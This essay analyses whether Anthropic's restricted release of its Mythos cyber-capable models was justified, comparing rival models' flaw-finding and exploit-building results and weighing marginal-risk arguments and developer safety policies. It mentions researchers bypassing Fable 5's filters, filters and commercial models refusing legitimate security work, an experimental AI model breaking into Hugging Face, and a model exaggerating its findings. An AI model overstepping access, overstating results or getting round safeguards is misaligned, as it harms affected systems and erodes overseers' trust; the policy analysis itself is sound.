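Vidoc still knew which file to scan. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has to search thousands of files, most of which have no serious flaws. In *System Over Model*, Fort tested this harder task with a simple program that feeds every file in a project to a cheap model. The model writes notes on what the file does, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times.

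He first checked the program on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, three other models found it in two, and Qwen3 32B found it in one. Only Qwen raised a false alarm on the repaired version, once. The false alarms from his earlier test mostly disappeared once the program made the models check their own work.

Fort then ran the program on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. The scan took ten hours with a cheap OpenAI model and flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. He reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, including a memory error that had apparently been there for about 26 years, though FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model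 fees.

So a competent researcher with very little money could find old, unknown flaws in an important operating system without Mythos Preview. But Fort had written the program's instructions to look for the broad class of errors that includes the FreeBSD flaw, and he did not report that the program found the OpenBSD flaw. He also expected it to miss many of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

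None of these testers ran Mythos Preview on the same files, so they could show what other models find but couldn't measure how much more often Mythos Preview finds it. Carlini and colleagues reported that the OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. They spread those runs over many files, so the figures don't show how often the model would find the flaw if given the file that contains it.

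### The cURL scan

Sceptics often cite the result from cURL, a data-transfer program used in a vast number of products. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that Mythos found one low-severity problem in its first scan. Epoch AI adds that the scan also raised four false alarms. Stenberg said he saw no evidence that Mythos was more advanced than earlier tools at finding problems.

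Mythos Preview may have been no better than the earlier tools, or those tools may have left it little to find, since several AI scanners had already examined cURL. Later findings count against the second explanation. AISLE scanned cURL after Mythos did, and Fort says AISLE received six official vulnerability numbers for flaws that Mythos had missed, including the oldest flaw ever found in the program. In November, Stenberg reported that an automated scanner run by Anthropic had sent him 45 more suspected vulnerabilities. The scanner rated 44 of them low severity and one medium.

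So there was plenty left to find, though most of it seems to have been minor. The first scan may also have been light. The penetration tester considers the cURL result real but not decisive, because the security company Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reported the opposite.

### Results from the partners

According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks, but it credited OpenAI's models as well. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June.

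Epoch AI also counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise came just when Anthropic released the model to its partners, but the partners had also just received up to $100 million in free use. If Anthropic had offered them the same amount of free use of Opus 4.6, they might have found many of the same flaws.

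Carlini and colleagues mention that they had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that every one was real. Anthropic's own published record therefore supports the critics on this point, since it shows that a model on public sale could find real flaws in one of the most heavily tested programs in the world.

Another of Anthropic's experiments compares the two models better because both had the same number of attempts. The team ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth. Mythos Preview also reached the top level, where the model takes complete control of the program, ten times, while Opus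 4.6 never did.

### Building working attacks

The difference was clearest on Firefox. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the part of the browser that runs web pages' code into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. If that is typical, restricting the model mattered most for people who could not have built an attack without it.

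In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, gave this ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the release. They were most concerned that the model could build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The Firefox numbers were already in the technical post of 7 April, before anyone had challenged the company, which is evidence that Anthropic did not shift its emphasis to exploits only after AISLE showed that other models could find the flaws. But the announcement opened with the thousands of flaws the model had found, so critics had good reason to test that claim first.

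No critic demonstrated that other models could match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fort asked small models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw and found their answers plausible, but he never ran the exploits they proposed. He conceded that Mythos-class models probably have a distinct advantage in the inventive engineering that an exploit needs, though he expected the gap to narrow if testers gave the small models tools. Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full exploit.

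Outsiders with access to Mythos Preview mostly confirmed the advantage. The security company XBOW (2026) found it a significant step up over every existing model on a private test of attacks on websites. XBOW called the model extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at checking that exploits worked, and said the model tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos Preview was not the best choice once XBOW adjusted the results for estimated running cost, because a cheaper model given more time could be more accurate for less money. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore have lost less from the restriction than the raw scores suggest, at least for attacks on websites.

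AISI provides the most useful outside evidence, since it had access to Mythos Preview and doesn't sell models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

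In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. Epoch AI reports that the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. AISI's first evaluation therefore probably used the early version and understated the capability of the version the partners received. The simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

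### GPT-5.5

Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Sceptics pointed out that it equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe had followed.

Epoch AI objected that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy. On newer and harder tests, particularly those that require complete exploits, it found Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the earlier trend and Mythos Preview seven months ahead. The ranges around those estimates overlap, and by October the two models were only three points apart on Epoch AI's updated index. GPT-5.5 was probably still somewhat weaker, though the gap may be smaller than "much better" suggests.

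Outsiders can't easily check this difference. ExploitBench, one of the harder tests, published full records of its runs for the other models Epoch AI used, but Epoch AI had only the average result on each flaw for the version of Mythos Preview that partners received.

The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without filters. OpenAI's public service had filters, and attacks that use a new model may take months to prepare or to come to light. The release is better evidence about filtered releases, which Anthropic tried in June. And GPT-5.5 was not on sale on 7 April, so its release can't show that the restriction was pointless from the start.

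### Who gained from each answer

AISLE and Vidoc both sell systems that do not depend on one company's model, and both concluded that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep found that a model works better when conventional scanning first picks out the places to look, a result that favors the scanning it sells. Anthropic gained attention and a reputation for power and responsibility. Its partners also had a stake. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview to participants through their own cloud services, and every partner had received free use.

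Still, several of them published results that weakened their own case. Fort added the false alarms to his article and put his prompts online, which allowed Semgrep to criticise them. Vidoc reported that its method found only part of two flaws and that GPT-5.4 missed a third. Anthropic disclosed how well Opus 4.6 could already find flaws. These admissions deserve more weight than the articles' headlines.

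### What other models could do, and when

The table compares Mythos Preview with models the public could use. It covers five abilities, because the answer differs for each.

| Ability | Available elsewhere on 7 April 2026? | Later matches |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has already singled out | Yes for simple flaws, even in small free models, though many also saw flaws in repaired code | Already matched |
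| Finding a flaw in a large body of code | Partly. Opus 4.6 and cheap models with a good set-up found some showcased flaws, but the hardest remained unreliable | Unclear, because no test was hard enough to separate the best models |
| Telling serious flaws from minor ones and false alarms | No match shown. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview better than earlier models | Unclear |
| Building a working exploit | No. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice on Firefox and Mythos Preview 181 times | GPT-5.5 came fairly close in late April, behind filters. The free model GLM-5.3 nearly matched it by September, in Anthropic's own test |
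| Attacking a small simulated network from start to finish | No. No other model had finished it | Four public closed models had done so by July, in tests with their filters off. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts that month |

The critics were right about the first ability and partly right about the second, but they wrongly treated flaw-finding as all that Anthropic had restricted. On 7 April, attackers without access to Mythos Preview had no public substitute for its skill at building exploits. The restriction could therefore have prevented harm at least until GPT-5.5 came out, and until about September against attackers who could not get past OpenAI's filters.

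Anthropic could not easily have released only the part of the capability that others already had. The same model finds the flaws and builds the exploits, so sharing the first ability while withholding the second requires filters that can tell the requests apart. Anthropic said in April that its filters were not good enough.

### Wider access in June, and the suspension

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, which had roughly 50 organisations, to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. On 9 June it released two versions of a slightly stronger model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters for risky subjects, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group with fewer safeguards. Existing users of Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. The US government and approved biology researchers also had access, according to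 Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Forrester puts the price at less than half that of Mythos Preview, and adds that Anthropic now kept all customers' data for 30 days, overriding earlier agreements to keep none.

Three days later both models went offline. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

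Anthropic published its objections the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, officials believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model identified a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

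Anthropic now used the availability argument itself, against a restriction on its own product. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, it said that the report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. In most cases Fable 5 had identified flaws, and in one it had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

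This comparison was better matched than the critics' tests in April because the other models had to reproduce exactly what Fable 5 had done. But Anthropic ran the comparison and had a great deal of revenue at stake. The comparison also showed only that other models could match what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and the government might have feared that a similar method would unlock more dangerous abilities that other models lacked. Anthropic replied that government bodies, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities.

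Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and didn't accuse the government of bad faith. It said that officials should have the power to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts. In effect, it argued that the restriction prevented almost no harm and was disproportionate.

The episode also showed that Fable 5's filters could withhold help that users would get anyway. Opus 4.8, which answers the requests they block, could find every flaw in the Amazon report. Anthropic explained that it had deliberately set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. A filter that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss some dangerous ones, whereas with a wide margin, most successful attempts to get round the filter reach only harmless material. The wide margin also means more refusals for users. After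 the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it would also interrupt more ordinary coding.

Anthropic then proposed four criteria for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. The first is a form of the availability test. A method scores low if existing tools, including weaker models, can already do what it unlocks. The other three are how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people could discover it.

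The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models by 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access that security teams could apply for, and moved the existing partners to one called Specialized Access. By November the newest model in the line was Mythos 5.2. Its price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, but only vetted security and biology organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still gives the risk of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as the reason for the restriction.

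## When is a capability still worth restricting although others offer it?

Anthropic's researchers reported in September 2026 that the free model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. In November the company was still limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Mythos 5.2 is newer than Mythos Preview, so it may well be ahead of any free model. If a free model did equal it, the reasoning behind the availability test implies that the restriction would prevent no harm. That follows only if everyone who wanted to misuse Mythos 5.2 would use the free model instead, and if a restriction's only benefit is stopping misuse now. Defenders of restrictions dispute both assumptions.

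### People who would not switch

Some people who would misuse a model won't look for another one when they can't have it. The amount of misuse a restriction prevents is then:

misuse prevented = misuse attempts per month × share who do not switch × months

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would make 100 attempts at misuse a month if anyone could use the model, and that they abandon 30% of those attempts when they find it restricted. Over six months the restriction prevents 100 × 0.3 × 6 = 180 attempts. If they abandon only 5%, it prevents 30.

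GovAI doubts that all attackers would switch to another model. They would have to know that the other model can help them, but they may pick a famous model over a more capable one they have never heard of. Switching would also have to be easy, and moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can take a lot of work. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need about a hundred high-end chips, at some $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can afford that than can download a file. Even deleting a model from the popular download sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although determined ones can still find copies.

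These barriers may be lower than they look. Attackers needn't buy any chips, because the companies that publish open-weight models also sell access to them. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, although the model stalled well before the end of the attack. Nor are the models obscure. In August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cited in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026). (People who use OpenRouter have gone there to choose between models, so they are more willing to switch than most.)

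The share who do not switch will probably also shrink over time. Tse and colleagues point out that an expert team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for people without that skill to download. If the share in the example is 30% for the first two months, 15% for the next two and 7.5% for the last two, the restriction prevents 105 attempts instead of 180.

The people who give up are also likely to be the least dangerous. Suppose their attempts would have had a 2% chance of success with the restricted model, while those of the people who switch would have had a 20% chance. If 30% give up throughout a six-month period, the restriction prevents 180 attempts, but fewer than four would have succeeded. The people who switch to an equally good free model carry out 84 successful attacks. If the free model is slightly worse and lowers their chance of success to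 18%, the restriction prevents about eight more successful attacks. A restriction can therefore prevent more successful attacks by pushing people to a slightly worse model than by making others give up.

An attacker who already has an unrestricted model could still gain from a restricted one, because two models with the same test score may be good at different things. GovAI thinks a second model would probably add something, and cites research by Jones and colleagues on how people can misuse several models in combination, each supplying what another lacks.

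These benefits have to outweigh the trouble the restriction causes everyone else. Hall reports that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, the company first tried using commercial American models to study the attack. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face could switch as easily as an attacker could, but a bank whose rules forbid foreign models might not be able to. Vetting helps some users more than others. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

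Suppose a filter refuses 10,000 legitimate requests a month, and one in ten comes from a user who has nowhere else to go. Over six months, 6,000 legitimate requests go unanswered. If the restriction prevents 180 attempted attacks in that time, about 33 legitimate requests go unanswered for each attempt prevented. If it prevents 30, the figure is 200. Someone might accept 200 unanswered requests to stop an attack on a hospital, but probably not to stop a prank on a school website, so the developer has to know how serious the attacks are as well as how many there are.

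### Time to prepare

A restriction can also help by delaying misuse. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, and describes it as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to act before attackers may get the same abilities without the safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to use the time to improve their basic protections and adopt AI-assisted defences.

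Lambert also thinks the delay is useful. He put it at 6 to 18 months and called it a "total blessing" because it allows some monitoring of the frontier while a lively open ecosystem survives. His support is more persuasive because he was arguing against people who wanted to curb open-weight models after the Mythos announcement.

The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly defenders work. If, again with invented numbers, a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software and maintainers repair 500 a month, they will repair 2,000 during a four-month lag and 3,500 during a seven-month lag. Either way, most of the flaws will still be open to attackers. Lambert asked how much people could clean up with a few months of private access to Mythos, and what would never get fixed. Repairs started slowly, and maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the model's findings when Anthropic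 announced it.

Delay can also make a later release safer. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models would be too risky to publish at first but might become safe to publish once society was more resilient and safety techniques had improved. Tse and colleagues similarly hold that the same capability can pose an unacceptable risk at one time and an acceptable one at another.

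Delay stops being a reason to restrict a model once an unguarded free model matches it. But if the developer has built a better model by then, the same argument applies to that one. A company that improves its models every few months could therefore justify restricting its newest model for years. Critics have to compare the free model with the model that is restricted now, not with an earlier one that was in the news.

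The argument is also stronger for some restrictions than for others. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public behind filters, and six months later the best open-weight model hadn't quite caught up with it on Epoch AI's cyber index. All of OpenAI's customers had that time to prepare, whereas only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in its first weeks, and about 200 by June. Lambert objects to relying on one private company to determine the security of infrastructure that the whole world uses. He adds that open models near the level of Mythos would in some ways make the danger easier for outsiders to assess. If filters work, the time open models take to catch up is a reason to give many defenders filtered access. Limiting a model to a short list of customers makes sense mainly when filters don't work well enough, as Anthropic said of its own filters in April.

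### Rivals with safeguards of their own

Attackers may be unable to use a rival's model if it has good filters or is sold only to vetted customers. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, with filters that stop 90%, 95% and 99% of the attackers who try them. If the filters fail independently, an attacker who tries all three has about a 15% chance of getting past at least one. If the company with the strictest filter removes it because two rivals sell the same capability, every attacker can get through by using its model. Critics who overlook the rivals' filters would therefore be wrong to call the strictest filter useless.

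This reason holds only while every other model with the capability has safeguards. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

It also holds only if rivals' safeguards work, which GovAI says is hard to find out. Companies keep some of their protections secret, a model's behaviour may not reveal them all, and different techniques can be equally effective. GovAI also doubts that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. It is concerned that a company under commercial pressure will underrate its rivals' protections and then weaken its own. A company that profits from a restriction could instead overrate its rivals' protections, since it has a reason to believe they work.

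### Small additions

Each developer may be right that its own release adds only a little risk, but these increases compound. If ten developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 2%, and each justifies its release by pointing to the models already on the market, the total risk goes up by about 22%. After 35 such releases, it has doubled.

Several groups have argued against marginal-risk reasoning because small increases in risk compound. Alaga and Chen make this argument in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites them for it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Berkeley researchers, says that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially, since developers publish more models every year. Tse and colleagues agree that small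 increases compound, which is a notable concession because Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, publishes open-weight models.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can make any increase look small by splitting it into smaller steps. A 2% monthly increase, for example, becomes four weekly increases of about 0.5%. A limit on the size of each step would therefore restrain nobody. The post suggests that a limit would have to cover the rate of increase, though its author had never seen anyone propose one.

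A commenter replied with a calculation in which a third developer adds little risk. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. With one developer the risk of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to 89.3%, an increase of less than three percentage points. The increases shrink because the catastrophe can happen only once, and the earlier developers have probably already caused it. The author accepted this and edited the post, but noted that simple addition is more accurate when each risk is small. If three independent developers each pose a 1% risk, the total is 2.97%, almost three times the risk from one.

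The risk added by matching an available capability depends on the type of harm. For misuse, a model that exactly matches an existing one adds almost no risk, and even ten such models add almost none together. But real matches are imperfect. Each new model may be slightly better, cheaper or easier to set up than the last, and the added risks accumulate even though people call each model "already available". Where the danger is that a model itself escapes human control, the existence of an equivalent model doesn't make another one any safer. In GovAI's example, if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second equally risky model could double the probability.

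The usual reply is that one developer cannot stop the rise. If the tenth developer in the example holds its model back, the total still goes up by 19.5% instead of 21.9%. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere, and asked, "What's the alternative?" Google DeepMind similarly warns in its safety policy, which GovAI quotes, that some precautions lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

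An analogy from GovAI shows what is wrong with using a capability's availability elsewhere as an excuse. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to give him cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, because the other four didn't protect him either. Courts in some countries would hold all five liable. But their reasoning is about who is responsible for the harm, and it doesn't show that a mask from one mine would have saved him.

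A common baseline would at least show the total increase in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts AI with most mature safety-critical industries, which judge a system by criteria set in advance against a stable baseline. If all ten developers in the example measured from the same starting point, the tenth would have to report that risk had risen by 22%, though it had added only 2% itself. It still couldn't reduce the total alone, but neither it nor a regulator could treat the situation as normal. Alaga and Chen advise developers to say which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable.

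### Setting an example

A developer might restrict its model in the hope that others will do the same. In the example of ten developers, holding back alone saves 2.4 percentage points of the 21.9. If it also had a one-in-ten chance of persuading the other nine, the expected saving would rise to about 4.3 points. A restriction that seems to achieve almost nothing on its own could therefore be worth keeping for even a small chance of influencing others. GovAI describes the same effect in reverse. When each company judges itself against its rivals, the least careful one sets the standard, and a single defector can lead the rest to lower their safeguards.

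There is some evidence that staged release is spreading. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Its framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI now recommends staged releases for risky models and suspending the release of the most dangerous ones. But Z.AI may have reached the same view without Anthropic's example, and it eventually published the weights, so it copied at most the delay.

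When one developer restricts a capability alone, its example can also discourage others from following, because users it turns away go to rivals, which may reward those rivals for not holding back. Lambert warns that if the United States stops building the best open models, another country will become the centre of that work, and Americans will lose their influence over how it develops. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that this shift is already happening commercially, whatever its effect on safety.

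### Releases that nobody can take back

Seger and colleagues observed in 2023 that publishing a model's weights has no "undo" function. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can issue a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw have every reason to keep the old one. The order of events therefore matters, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, as Tse and colleagues point out.

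A developer that is unsure whether a rival's model matches its own has reason to keep its weights private for now. It can still publish them three months later if the delay proves unnecessary, but it can't take them back if it publishes because it misread a rival's test score. Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime, for example by comparing the two models. If it runs no tests, it will be just as uncertain after three months.

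The argument that release is irreversible is much weaker for a model that people can use only through the developer's service. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of releasing them, when the government's export order arrived. A developer can also tighten a closed model's filters after release, so the irreversibility of publishing weights is no reason to limit such a model to a few customers. But the developer can't reverse the damage from attacks that happen before it reacts, or recover answers that a rival has already used for distillation.

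A restriction can also have permanent effects. If a filter stops a hospital's security team from finding a flaw and criminals find it first, lifting the filter afterwards won't help the hospital. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible too, but if an equally capable open-weight model is already in circulation, a second release makes less difference unless the new model is easier to use or has a skill the old one lacks.

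### What a developer could check and publish

The need for time to prepare is the easiest of these reasons to check, because the developer can name the repairs it is waiting for and report how many are done. It can also say in advance what will end the restriction, such as the release of a free model without safeguards that matches the restricted one on a particular test. Anthropic has published figures for the flaws its partners found, but it never committed to releasing Mythos Preview once others caught up.

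A developer that thinks many attackers won't switch to another model can publish how many malicious requests it blocks each month, with an estimate of how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. It can't see where blocked users go next, so it would have to estimate the share who give up. Investigators' reports on which models criminals use would help. If nearly all the attackers it banned soon turned up using a free model, the developer would have to drop the argument. To test rivals' safeguards, it can send the same dangerous requests to each public service and publish the share that succeeded, but not the requests themselves.

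It is harder to hold a developer to the argument that small risks add up. If it says only that every small addition counts, no rival's release could prove it wrong, because any model adds something. Others could dispute the argument if the developer published its own estimate of the total risk against a fixed baseline. The hope of setting an example is also hard to test unless the developer says whom it expects to follow and by when. Otherwise it can claim success if rivals copy the restriction and say they need more time if they don't.

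Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so nobody can refute the argument from irreversibility. But that argument would justify keeping every model closed, including harmless ones, regardless of what rivals have released. A company that withheld its weights only to protect its sales could truthfully cite irreversibility every time.

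## Do developers loosen restrictions once rivals catch up?

A developer's conduct over time is a better test of its motive than a comparison of its restricted model with rivals on a single day. On that day, the developer may not know what its rivals can do, but after some months that excuse no longer holds. If it restricted a capability because nobody else offered it, once somebody does, it should either lift the restriction or give another reason for keeping it.

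The earlier invented example shows how much time can matter. The observer began with a 60% chance that the motive was safety, 20% that it was exclusive control and 20% that it was other commercial reasons. Learning of a match lowered the chance of safety only to 55%. Now imagine that a public test showed a free model to be just as good six months ago, and the developer still restricts its model and calls it unique. A safety-minded developer would seldom do that, so the observer lowers the probability of this behavior under a safety motive from 0.2 to 0.05, leaving it at 0.1 for exclusive control and 0.4 for other commercial reasons. The chance that the motive was safety then falls to 23%, and the chance that it was other commercial reasons rises to 62%.

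The observer learns much less if the developer lifts the restriction. With chances of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the probability that safety was the motive rises only from 60% to 66%. A developer that wanted exclusive control also has little reason to keep a restriction once rivals catch up. Lifting it is weak evidence of good faith, but repeating an outdated reason for months is fairly strong evidence that it was never the real one.

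When rivals catch up, developers often keep the restriction and give a new reason for it. That reason may be good, but it would be more believable if the developer had mentioned it at the start instead of in the week a rival published its model.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Some developers have written down what they would do if a rival released something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each field, a model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Limiting a model to trusted users counts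 as a safeguard.

If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

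Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets these conditions. If OpenAI loosened its cyber safeguards because of a free model but announced nothing, or offered no evidence that its own safeguards were still stronger, it would be breaking its own rule. But the clause permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards and doesn't require it to, so a critic who thinks a restriction has become pointless can't use the clause to show that OpenAI should have lifted it.

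A rival's release also doesn't change how dangerous OpenAI considers its own model. For example, OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the model would remain High even if free models offered the same help. OpenAI may still take rivals into account when deciding how closely to guard the model.

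OpenAI announced the clause in April 2025, writing "we may adjust our requirements", and the line drew criticism. Fortune (2025) reported the line along with a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival.

Such clauses could lead developers to lower their standards together. Suppose three companies have filters that stop 99%, 95% and 90% of attackers, and a fourth releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. If the first three all had OpenAI's clause, each could argue for dropping to 65% and still truthfully call itself more protective than the newcomer. If the next newcomer's filters stopped only 30%, the three could argue for going lower again.

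OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it is weakest when the rival's model is open-weight. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards, so almost any filter a developer keeps on its own model is more protective. If the open-weight model is as capable, the developer can also honestly judge that loosening its filters adds little risk. These small additions still accumulate, as in the argument about compounding risk.

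One argument for the clause is that a company under commercial pressure might loosen its safeguards anyway, and a written rule at least obliges it to do so in public. Much depends on who decides whether the conditions hold. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders advises, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework's handling of the level of assurance and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

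OpenAI's clause on rivals may not survive in its present form. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September it placed its Astra model at that level. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 rules but also described the safeguards that critical capabilities would require. Anyone relying on the clause would need to check that the rewritten framework still contains it.

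### Anthropic's significant lead

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

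GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another justification. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a danger threshold triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend on its competitors. Under one, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

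Anthropic has also committed to strengthening its safety measures when competitors strengthen theirs. If every competitor with a highly capable model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay its models in the meantime.

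The lead condition is a clear example of a restriction justified by uniqueness, because the duty to hold back ends when the developer is no longer alone. But it applies to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research, not by their hacking ability. Either the model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. A model could be better at hacking than any other and still not meet that definition. The condition therefore doesn't require Anthropic to restrict its Mythos models, or to stop restricting them once rivals catch up.

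Even where the condition applies, outsiders would struggle to enforce it because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead. The company warns that it will often lack enough information about competitors, and when it wants to release a model, it has an incentive to believe that rivals are close behind. Outsiders can check that belief against what the company tells other audiences. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead, and public statements like this make it harder for the company to deny having a lead when a delay would be expensive.

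Anthropic also aims to have independent experts review its risk reports and publish their disagreements. About once a year, an outside party will check whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic publishes and logs every change to the policy, so it can't quietly loosen the written rule.

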